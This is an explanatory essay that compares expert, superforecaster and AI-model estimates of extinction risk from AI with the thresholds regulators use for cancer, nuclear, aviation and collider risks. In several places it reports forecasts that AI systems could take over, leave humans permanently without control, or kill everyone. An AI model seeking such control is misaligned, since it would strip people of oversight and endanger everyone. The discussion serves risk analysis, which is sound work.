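# Does a one-percent chance of human extinction from AI count as reassuring?

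## What does a one-percent estimate of extinction say?

In recent years, researchers have asked panels of experts, experienced forecasters and, lately, AI models how likely AI is to kill all or a large part of humanity. Many of the answers are close to one percent. Some well-known AI scientists put the chance at 10% or more, so one percent sounds like good news by comparison.

A one-percent risk would not be reassuring in aviation. If one flight in a hundred crashed, an airliner making four trips a day would last 25 days on average. Regulators act on much smaller risks. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* describes how the agency estimates the number of fatal accidents a known defect would cause over the remaining life of all the affected aircraft. A result above 0.02 requires the agency to order a remedy, according to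 a report on Boeing's 737 MAX in The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state. That is about a 2% chance of one crash across the whole fleet over several decades. A one-percent result would fall below that threshold, though not by much, and it would refer to the loss of a single aeroplane rather than human extinction.

So the same number can sound mild or alarming, partly because "one percent" on its own is not yet an estimate of anything.

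### An outcome and a date

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert predictions tend to be vague, and so made it a rule to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline, and wait. Harford concedes that waiting is a poor way to test a prediction that everyone will die. The rest of the rule still holds, because nobody can compare two probability estimates without knowing what event each one refers to and by what date.

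Extinction means the death of all humans. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. In the forecasting surveys that follow, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people, many times the toll of both world wars. Permanent loss of control means that AI systems run the world and people may survive but have no say in it.

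People use the informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI ends in disaster, for different outcomes. Shendruk (2026) takes it to mean extinction in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use it that way, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar list and adds that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom).

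Estimates of AI risk can vary greatly with the outcome being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI harm between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 2% for an AI-caused event that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. In a survey of 272 experts by the University of Queensland and MIT, respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, according to a chart that Scribner reproduces. The survey's numbers are startlingly high partly because it set a much lower threshold than extinction. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*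 (2026) explains that a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a democratic collapse was enough to count as a catastrophe.

Leaving out the date also matters. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline, and got a median of 10%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean was so much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

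Even when a forecaster supplies a date, others can misreport it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) records that on 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Within two weeks, both Shendruk and the headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave the date as 2030. The writers may have merged Hubinger's post with the one he was answering, in which the departing Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spoke of "the end of the decade". Moving the date for a 10% chance from 2036 to the end of 2030 raises the annual risk from about 1% to about 2.4%.

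### The estimates near one percent

The best-known low figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for accuracy and for good arguments. For distant dates, where nobody could check accuracy in time, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

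Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. (Extinction here included a world population below 5,000.) One percent falls between the two medians. People can easily mistake it for the superforecasters' estimate for AI because superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

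The superforecasters came closest to one percent for AI in a follow-up survey. The organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among the AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question was looser because it did not name AI as the cause, but the result suggests that the superforecasters were calm in the 2022 tournament, which closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive in time.

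Two newer sets of forecasts often appear beside these, but both estimate the risk of global catastrophe, not extinction. They are the 2026 LEAP survey and the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026 that shows forecasts made by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the headline figures for both.

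| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
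| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | Catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | Catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI models, 2026 | Catastrophe | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts of 2026 gave lower figures than the tournament's AI experts had given four years earlier, but these were different panels, so the drop may not reflect a change in anyone's views. The comparison between LEAP's own scenarios is more informative. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by then, and the experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high as in the slow scenario. Using the LEAP numbers therefore requires judging which scenario is more likely. The speed of progress over the past year is a reason to give the rapid scenario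 more weight. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes great leaps in frontier systems' autonomy, cyber capability and ability to speed up AI research itself.

AIRO's figures are medians of estimates from only four models, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. The models are rerun every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which may be why Harford gives less than 5% for 2050 while the launch post gave 6%.

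Catastrophe forecasts give only a rough estimate of the chance of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' extinction figure for 2100 was about 18% of their catastrophe figure, and for the AI experts the share was 25%. If the same shares hold for the LEAP experts' 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of extinction by 2100 is between 0.9% and 1.25%. For AIRO's 12.3%, it is between 2.2% and 3.1%. No LEAP panellist has endorsed this calculation, and dividing one median by another is imprecise. But it makes "about one percent by 2100" a defensible shorthand for what a typical expert on the panel might say about extinction, however reliable such forecasts turn out to be.

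Estimates of the risk range from well below one percent to well above it. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the root of their disagreement. The institute reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

### The figures of ten percent and more

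Hubinger gives the plainest of the high estimates, a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years. The same evening, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote more loosely of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and gave no percentage.

In an interview that Fortune quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave odds of 10% to 20% that "these things will take over", and he called the number a wild guess. He was surer of a much weaker claim, that the chance of an AI takeover is very likely above 1% and below 99%. Axios presents his 10% to 20% estimate as the chance that AI causes human extinction, but a takeover might not kill everyone.

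Newspapers, and even professional forecasters, sometimes report an estimate of catastrophe as an estimate of extinction. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate, a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither statement mentions extinction or gives a year. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute, in its post launching AIRO, wrote that Amodei estimated a 25% chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades.

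This affects how much the high and low figures disagree. Hubinger does disagree with the tournament's AI experts, since he puts the chance of extinction above 10% by 2036 and they put it at 1.1% by 2050. But Amodei's 25% may not conflict with any of the low estimates. Someone could accept it, expect most of the bad futures to be tyrannies or ruinous wars, and still put the chance of extinction at one percent.

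### From a century to a year

Safety rules often use risk per year, so comparing the forecasts with them requires converting the forecasts to annual risks. If the chance of extinction in any one year is a constant *p*, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A total of 1% over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 gives a *p* of about 0.0136%, or 1 in 7,400 a year. A total of 1% within ten years gives about 1 in 1,000 a year. For risks this small, dividing the total by the number of years gives almost the same answer. Hubinger's 10% in ten years is about 1 in 95 a year.

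Some rules instead limit lifetime risk, the chance of harm over about 70 years. An estimate of one percent by 2100 covers nearly the same period, so it can be compared with such a limit with little adjustment.

Spreading the risk evenly over the years is a simplification, and the forecasters do not expect the risk to follow that pattern. AIRO's models put the chance of a catastrophe in the next twelve months at 1 in 10,000. Their figures for 2030 and 2050 imply a chance of about 1 in 350 for each year between those dates. The tournament's superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk after 2050. If forecasts like these are right, the yearly average overstates the risk for the coming year and understates it for some later years.

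### Three senses of "reassuring"

AIRO also puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Harford reports this figure and adds, "You may or may not find this reassuring." Whether one should depends partly on what "reassuring" means, because people use the word for three different claims.

A one-percent estimate can be reassuring in the sense that the risk is lower than the listener feared. Someone who believed Hubinger's figure, and whom the forecasters then persuaded that the risk over the same ten years was one percent, would have good reason for relief, because their estimate would have fallen at least tenfold. Reassurance in this sense depends entirely on what the listener believed before, and one percent is bad news for someone who had never imagined that AI could kill everybody.

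Calling a risk negligible means claiming that it is too small to need action. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median estimate well under one percent, but they did not treat the risk as negligible. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers and a notional $50 billion among the major threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share every time, except in the closing survey, when the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk.

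A risk that is not negligible may also be acceptable if the benefits that come with it are large enough. A patient may agree to an operation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of death because she thinks the illness is worse, and the decision is hers to make.

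## How small must a risk be before regulators ignore it?

Regulators borrowed the term *de minimis* from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles." A de minimis risk is so small that an agency ignores it without considering what it would cost to reduce or who benefits from it. Calling a risk de minimis is therefore a stronger claim than calling it acceptable, because it means the risk is negligible.

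For chemicals that cause cancer, regulators' usual threshold is a lifetime risk of one in a million. A one-percent chance of extinction is 10,000 times as large, and people who find the AI forecasts alarming sometimes compare the two. Whether the comparison is valid depends on where the one-in-a-million figure came from and how regulators use it.

### From zero to one in 100 million

American food law began with a much stricter rule. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, named after New York congressman James Delaney, under which no food additive counts as safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause does not mention dose. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, recounts that the Eisenhower administration thought the wording unnecessary but changed its mind in the two weeks before the debate. Congress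 later added similar clauses to the laws on food colourings and drugs for farm animals.

Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the government found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries, and the health secretary advised Americans not to buy any. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traces the modern threshold of one in a million (10-6 in scientific notation) to the panic that followed. The secretary's department asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels. The institute's director gave part of the problem to a statistician, Nathan Mantel, asking him to work out how many laboratory animals it takes to show that a substance is safe.

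Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, rejected zero risk as a standard because no experiment can show that a dose is perfectly safe. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, because a dose that gave tumours to 4.5% of mice would spare all 100 about once in a hundred trials ((1 − 0.045)^100 ≈ 0.01). Testing 1,000 mice and finding no tumours lowers that upper limit only to 0.46%. To show directly that the risk was below 1 in 100 million, a laboratory would need some 460 million mice. Mantel and Bryan added that demanding absolute safety can let large hazards through, since officials who insist on it end up accepting a clean result from a hundred animals as proof.

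Mantel and Bryan instead proposed choosing a very small risk, which they called "virtual safety", and calculating the dose that would produce it. They chose 1 in 100 million. Their calculation assumes that risk falls more slowly with dose than experiments usually suggest, so that any error is likely to be on the side of caution. On the normal curve, a risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the mean and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below it, a difference of 3.917. Mantel and Bryan assumed that each tenfold cut in dose lowers the risk by one standard deviation on this curve, so the virtually safe dose is the dose the mice received divided by 10^3.917, or about 8,300.

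They openly acknowledged that the target was arbitrary and wrote that other definitions of virtual safety would be acceptable as conditions required. Mantel later said of the choice, "We just pulled it out of a hat," according to Kelly.

### How the number became one in a million

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a number of this kind because Congress had made an exception to the Delaney clause. The exception let farmers give animals a carcinogenic drug as long as "no residue" of it turned up in the food. The drug at issue was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster. Doctors had also prescribed it to pregnant women, and in 1970 researchers identified it as the probable cause of vaginal cancers in those women's daughters.

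Whether a chemist finds a residue in food depends on how sensitive the test is. Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, recalls from his years as an FDA scientist that a potent carcinogen could remain in food at higher levels than a weak one because the potent one was harder to detect. The agency had to decide how sensitive a test must be, and therefore how much risk it was willing to leave undetected.

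The FDA took its first answer directly from Mantel and Bryan. It published its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 19 July 1973. Officials gave 1 in 100 million as an example of a minimal risk and described the resulting limit as "arbitrary but conservative".

In February 1977 the FDA raised the tolerated risk from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of research notes, quotes the notices explaining the change. Many people had written in to object that the old limit was needlessly strict, and the commissioner agreed that it was "unduly limiting" for little gain in public health. By 1979 the FDA had also said that the permitted risk should be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer, so that farmers could use the drugs Congress had meant to allow. Officials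 admitted that they found it hard to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and they took the stricter figure out of general caution. Rodricks, who credits the agency's general counsel Peter Barton Hutt with the idea, describes it as a policy choice and not a scientific one.

The change was less of a relaxation than it looks, because the strictness of a limit such as one in a million depends on the method used to calculate the risk. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* reports that by 1979 the FDA had also replaced Mantel and Bryan's curve with a straight line, on which halving the dose halves the risk. For the hundred healthy mice, moving from one in 100 million to one in a million on the old curve raises the permitted dose about sevenfold, from 1/8,300 of what the mice received to roughly 1/1,100. On the straight line, the permitted dose for one in a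 million is 1/45,000 of what they received. In this example, the new standard is more than five times as strict as Mantel and Bryan's, even though it allows a stated risk a hundred times as high.

The FDA took another decade to settle the rule. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Cooper, 1985), by a former chief counsel of the agency, reports that the FDA was still revising its proposal in October 1985, partly because the required testing looked wildly impractical. The final version came out on 31 December 1987 and remains in force. Under the eCFR's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), a residue counts as no significant increase in cancer risk if it corresponds to a lifetime risk of at most 1 in a million in the test animals.

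By then regulators were using the number well beyond meat. Cooper describes how the FDA used it in 1980 to approve lead acetate, an animal carcinogen, as the colouring in a men's hair dye. In 1996 Congress tightened the law on pesticide residues in food, and Turner notes that the accompanying report put the new standard at one cancer per million lifetimes.

Kelly asked the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others where the one-in-a-million figure came from. None of them could name a source. One guessed that it "sounded like such a nice phrase", and an official at a federal agency told her she shouldn't be asking. She eventually traced it to the FDA notices, but her account of them is a little too bleak. She writes that the agency received only two comments, whereas the FDA referred to many, and the 1979 notice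 does give reasons. Those reasons concern a compromise between preventing cancer and keeping useful drugs available, and nobody had derived the number from evidence about how much risk people ought to bear.

Kelly's more useful complaint is that other agencies came to treat one in a million as the highest risk anyone may be asked to bear. The FDA had meant it as "essentially zero", a level below which it would ignore a risk. She compares the change to setting the speed limit at, say, one mile an hour, a speed at which a car is practically stationary.

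### Limits for chemicals, reactors and aircraft

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has mostly avoided that mistake by using a range. Its 1990 rules for hazardous-waste sites treat lifetime cancer risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as generally acceptable, with 1 in a million as the starting point for discussion. For air pollution, according to the National Academies, the agency generally considers that a risk of 1 in 10,000 may be acceptable for the most exposed person, but that as many people as possible should be below 1 in a million. Scientists outside the United States now use the same thresholds. *Contamination and Health Risk Assessment of Potentially Toxic Elements in Household Dust*, a 2025 study of homes in northern Thailand, treats a risk below 1 in a million as negligible and one above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable.

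Workers get less protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a federal limit on benzene, a carcinogenic solvent. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had tried to push exposure as low as technology allowed. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* explains that the court required OSHA to find first that benzene posed a significant risk. As a rough guide, the justices said that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a 1-in-1,000 chance from breathing petrol vapour significant.

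OSHA has since treated 1 in 1,000 over a working life as its benchmark, but has often allowed higher risks because employers could not feasibly reduce them further. The National Academies list the risks that remained under its limits in the 1980s: 5 to 16 in 1,000 for benzene, and 39 in 1,000 for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics. OSHA therefore knowingly left some workers with a cancer risk above one percent, which it called acceptable but never claimed was insignificant.

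Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, both thresholds are ten times lower. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for a plant to add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident. Accidents of all kinds kill about 1 American in 1,500 each year. A one percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is a yearly risk of 1 in 7,400, which would add about 20% to that existing risk.

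The best-known risk limit in aviation is one in a billion per flight-hour, the highest probability regulators accept for any single fault that could destroy an airliner. They started from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of those caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave an allowance of one in ten million for all such faults together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic faults and divided the allowance equally among them.

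These limits use different units, so the table converts one percent by 2100 into each of them, again assuming an even spread.

| What the limit covers | Period | Too high | Low enough | One percent by 2100, same period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer from one source, US public | Lifetime | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Cancer from one substance, US workers | 45 working years | 1 in 1,000 | None set | 1 in 160 |
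| Death from a UK nuclear accident, one member of the public | Year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 7,400 |
| UK nuclear accident killing 100 or more | Year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 7,400 |
| One catastrophic fault in an airliner | Flight-hour | 1 in a billion | None set | 15 in a billion |

One percent is over the upper limit in every row, but by very different margins. It is 100 times the top of the EPA's range but only about a third above the limit for an individual living near a British reactor. The aviation row is the weakest comparison. The hourly extinction risk of fifteen in a billion is well above the limit for one fault, but below the one in ten million that regulators allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together. Passengers also spend only a small part of their lives in the air, whereas the extinction risk applies every hour.

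### What agencies did in 132 cases

Published limits show how agencies intend to act. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) examines how they acted in 132 federal decisions for which officials had an estimate of the cancer risk before deciding whether to regulate. It considers the risk to the most exposed individual, the number of people exposed and the number of extra cancers expected in the whole population.

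Agencies always acted when an individual's lifetime risk was above about 4 in 1,000. They did not act on existing risks below one in a million, except in one case at the FDA. Travis and colleagues call a risk above the upper boundary *de manifestis*, meaning obvious to anyone of ordinary intelligence, and a risk below the lower one de minimis.

Both boundaries fell as the expected death toll rose. Where few people were exposed, agencies always acted above an individual risk of 4 in 1,000 and never below 1 in 10,000. Where the hazard reached the entire US population, the upper boundary dropped to about 3 in 10,000 and the lower to 1 in a million. The size of the exposed population predicted regulation well only when combined with the risk to each person, because the two together give the expected toll. The EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants even though the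 most exposed neighbours faced a risk of about 1 in 1,000. Officials conceded that the individual risk alone "might well have led to a decision to regulate", but they expected less than one cancer death a year.

Between the boundaries, agencies regulated only when saving a life would cost less than about $2 million. Above the upper boundary, they regulated whatever the cost.

The evidence for this pattern is less neat than the pattern itself. Travis and colleagues had both individual and population figures for only 58 of the public exposures, and they added 19 workplace decisions to cover cases where a few people face a high risk. All but six of the decisions behind the sloping boundaries date from 1980 or later, so they mostly reflect how the Reagan administration regulated. Before 1980, officials generally used one in a million regardless of how many people were exposed. Agencies were also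 inconsistent in some respects, and Kelly points out that the risk levels in different EPA rules for arsenic alone varied by a factor of a million.

Regulation also usually left risks above the lower boundary. A follow-up cited by the National Academies found that 70% of regulated carcinogens still carried a lifetime risk above one in a million, and 30% carried one above 1 in 10,000. Agencies can use one in a million to decide when to ignore a risk, but it is a poor guide to how much risk people still face after regulation.

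Extinction would affect the whole population, so the stricter pair of boundaries applies. One percent is about 33 times the level above which agencies always acted and 10,000 times the level below which they never acted. Even the most lenient boundary in the review, 4 in 1,000 for a hazard that threatens only a few people, is less than half of one percent.

### Is the comparison fair?

A critic could object that these numbers are different kinds of estimates. The cancer figures are upper bounds, which officials deliberately set high, while the median forecast of extinction is a best guess. When the FDA put the toll of the sweetener saccharin at 1,200 cancer deaths a year, it added that the true number lay between zero and 1,200.

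Allowing for this difference makes one percent look worse. If the true risk from a chemical is usually well below the official estimate, then agencies have been acting against true risks even smaller than 1 in 10,000. To treat AI the same way, a regulator would use a deliberately high estimate instead of the median. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% by 2100, and some serious forecasters put the risk well above 10%. The critic can fairly object that a cancer estimate comes from an experiment and a published formula, while an extinction forecast comes from judgement. That is a reason to question how much to trust the forecast, but it doesn't change the threshold.

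A stronger objection is that each limit covers only one source. The EPA's range applies to a single chemical or waste site, and aviation's one in a billion applies to a single fault. A forecast of extinction from AI covers every system that anyone will build this century. Kelly puts the lifetime cancer risk from background exposure to environmental contaminants at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so if we compare total risks, one percent is at the top of a range that people already live with.

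How much this helps depends on the number of sources. If a hundred AI projects shared the one percent equally, each would carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, the top of the EPA's range. In practice, a handful of companies build the most capable systems. If ten companies shared the one percent equally, each would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the top of that range and the level the Supreme Court gave as an example of a significant risk.

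Regulators also weigh costs, and they tolerate some large risks because the alternatives are worse. The FDA accepted a cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 from industrial pollutants in fish because the pollutants were everywhere and fish is good food. One in a million is therefore not a universal limit. This gives less support to accepting a one-percent risk, because in the cases that Travis and colleagues studied, agencies stopped considering cost once a risk was above the upper boundary. None of those cases, though, involved giving up anything as valuable as AI might be.

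Road crashes kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, about 1 in 8,500 of the population, which adds up to a little under one percent over 70 years. Mining was as dangerous in the 1980s. The National Academies put the risk of death over a 45-year career in such high-hazard work at 7.6 to 18.6 in 1,000. People still drive and work in mines despite these risks. For a young person who thinks only of their own survival, a one-percent chance of dying because of AI by 2100 is about as bad as their lifetime chance of dying in a crash.

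I would be odd, though, to conclude that one percent is negligible, because nobody ignores road deaths.

Governments license drivers, require seat belts and crash-test cars. In 1977 the FDA used the yearly risk of death on the road, then about 1 in 4,000, to show how small a risk of one in a million was. Drivers benefit from taking the risk and have some control over it, and miners earn a wage. People accept a one-percent risk on the roads under certain conditions, but whether AI meets such conditions is an open question.

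### When everyone bears the risk together

The comparison with roads and chemicals also ignores whether people are harmed independently or all at once, which makes the extinction forecast look less serious than it is. Suppose all 340 million Americans bear a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million from some additive. The additive would cause about 340 cancers, or roughly five a year. One person's cancer does not make another's more likely, so the total is predictable, with a 19-in-20 chance of falling between about 300 and 380. At Kelly's figure of a one-in-three lifetime chance of cancer from all causes, some 113 million of the same people would develop the disease anyway, so the extra 340 cases would be statistically undetectable.

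If the additive's risk were one percent and the cases were still independent, it would affect 3.4 million people over a lifetime, or nearly 49,000 a year, which is a slightly higher toll than that of road accidents. This would be a national scandal, but the country would survive.

A one-percent chance of extinction has the same average death toll as an independent one-percent risk to each person, but the possible outcomes are very different. With the extinction risk, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies of it and a 1% chance that all 340 million Americans die, along with everyone else on Earth. Independent risks essentially never kill everyone. If an additive had an independent one-in-a-million chance of harming each American, the probability that it would harm all of them would be a decimal point followed by about two billion zeros before the first nonzero digit.

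Some safety rules do set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The British nuclear limits are ten times stricter for an accident that kills a hundred people than for the risk to one person living nearby. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the country's large dams, lowers the tolerable chance of a failure in proportion to the number of people it would kill. This scaling gives no extra weight to large disasters, since it only keeps the expected number of deaths constant, but it would still push the limit for an event that kills billions far below anything in the table. Regulators wrote these rules for dam bursts and reactor accidents, so applying the formulas to human extinction takes them beyond their intended use.

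Regulators also assumed that somebody would be left to learn from a failure. Ordinary regulation relies heavily on this, as the history of the hormone DES shows. The government approved DES for livestock in the 1940s, and doctors gave it to pregnant women. After researchers linked it to cancer in 1970, the FDA prohibited its use in human medicine, spent years working out how much residue was too much, and ended its use in farm animals in 1979. The one-in-a-million rule grew out of that mistake. Regulators could set the number by trial and argument because the people harmed by the first attempt, terrible as it was for them, were a small part of a population that survived.

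## Has anyone set a limit for the risk of ending humanity?

No regulator appears to have set a limit on the risk of human extinction. A few scientists have, usually because someone had asked whether an upcoming experiment might destroy the world. Their limits range from three in a million for a single bomb test to one in a million billion per year, all far below one percent.

### The first atomic bomb

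Physicists working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and each fusion released enough energy to start others, the reaction could spread around the planet. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked through the physics and found no reason to expect such a reaction. But they allowed for a "distant probability" that it might spread in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and they recommended further work.

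Their report gave no numerical risk. The number usually cited comes from Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in the magazine American Weekly. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the test went ahead in July 1945.

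Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, one of the leading physicists at Los Alamos, about it. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

Kent thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck's account. This is weak evidence, since people leave magazine stories uncorrected for many reasons. But if the report is accurate, it shows what risk one senior official thought was tolerable in the middle of a world war. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 deaths on average. A one-percent chance is more than 3,000 times Compton's reported limit.

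### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A letter in Scientific American asked whether such a machine could make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea in his reply but mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that is absent from ordinary nuclei. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible".

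Reporters were interested anyway. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, recounts that Brookhaven's director appointed a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek. By the end of September they reported that no delay was warranted. Johnson notes that a delay could have benefited CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva that was working on similar experiments.

A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if several unlikely conditions were all met. Strange matter would have to be stable, strangelets would have to be able to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to produce one. That strangelet would then have to survive being slowed by ordinary matter and absorb nuclei without limit. The committee's *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" the disaster. Kent reports that physicists generally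 find the arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

The committee also gave an argument that relied less on theory. Heavy nuclei from space have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, so if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone. Its survival puts an upper bound on the risk, although the bound depends on how strangelets would form and how easily they would break up. For RHIC's planned ten-year run, the committee's figures implied a risk below 2 in 10 billion on the most favourable assumptions and below 1 in 10,000 on the least favourable. The committee said even the weakest bound left "a comfortable margin of error".

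A second group, led by Alvaro de Rújula of CERN, used the observed rate of exploding stars to arrive at a main bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk that a ten-year run of RHIC would destroy the Earth. The group called this bound "safe and stringent" and added that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that the bound doesn't imply this. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63%.

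Kent's main objection was that both groups had judged the probability without considering the size of the loss. He multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive. De Rújula's bound of 2 in 100 million gives an average of 120 deaths. The committee later tightened its weakest bound to 1 in 100,000, which still gives an average of 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly causing the same average number of deaths. De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

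I agree with Kent about the multiplication, but his figure of 60,000 is easy to misread because it is an upper limit. The evidence from the Moon is consistent with any risk below the bound, including zero, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right. He argued that a bound is reassuring on its own only if one would be willing to go ahead even if the risk were actually that high. The AI forecasts, by contrast, are best guesses of the actual risk.

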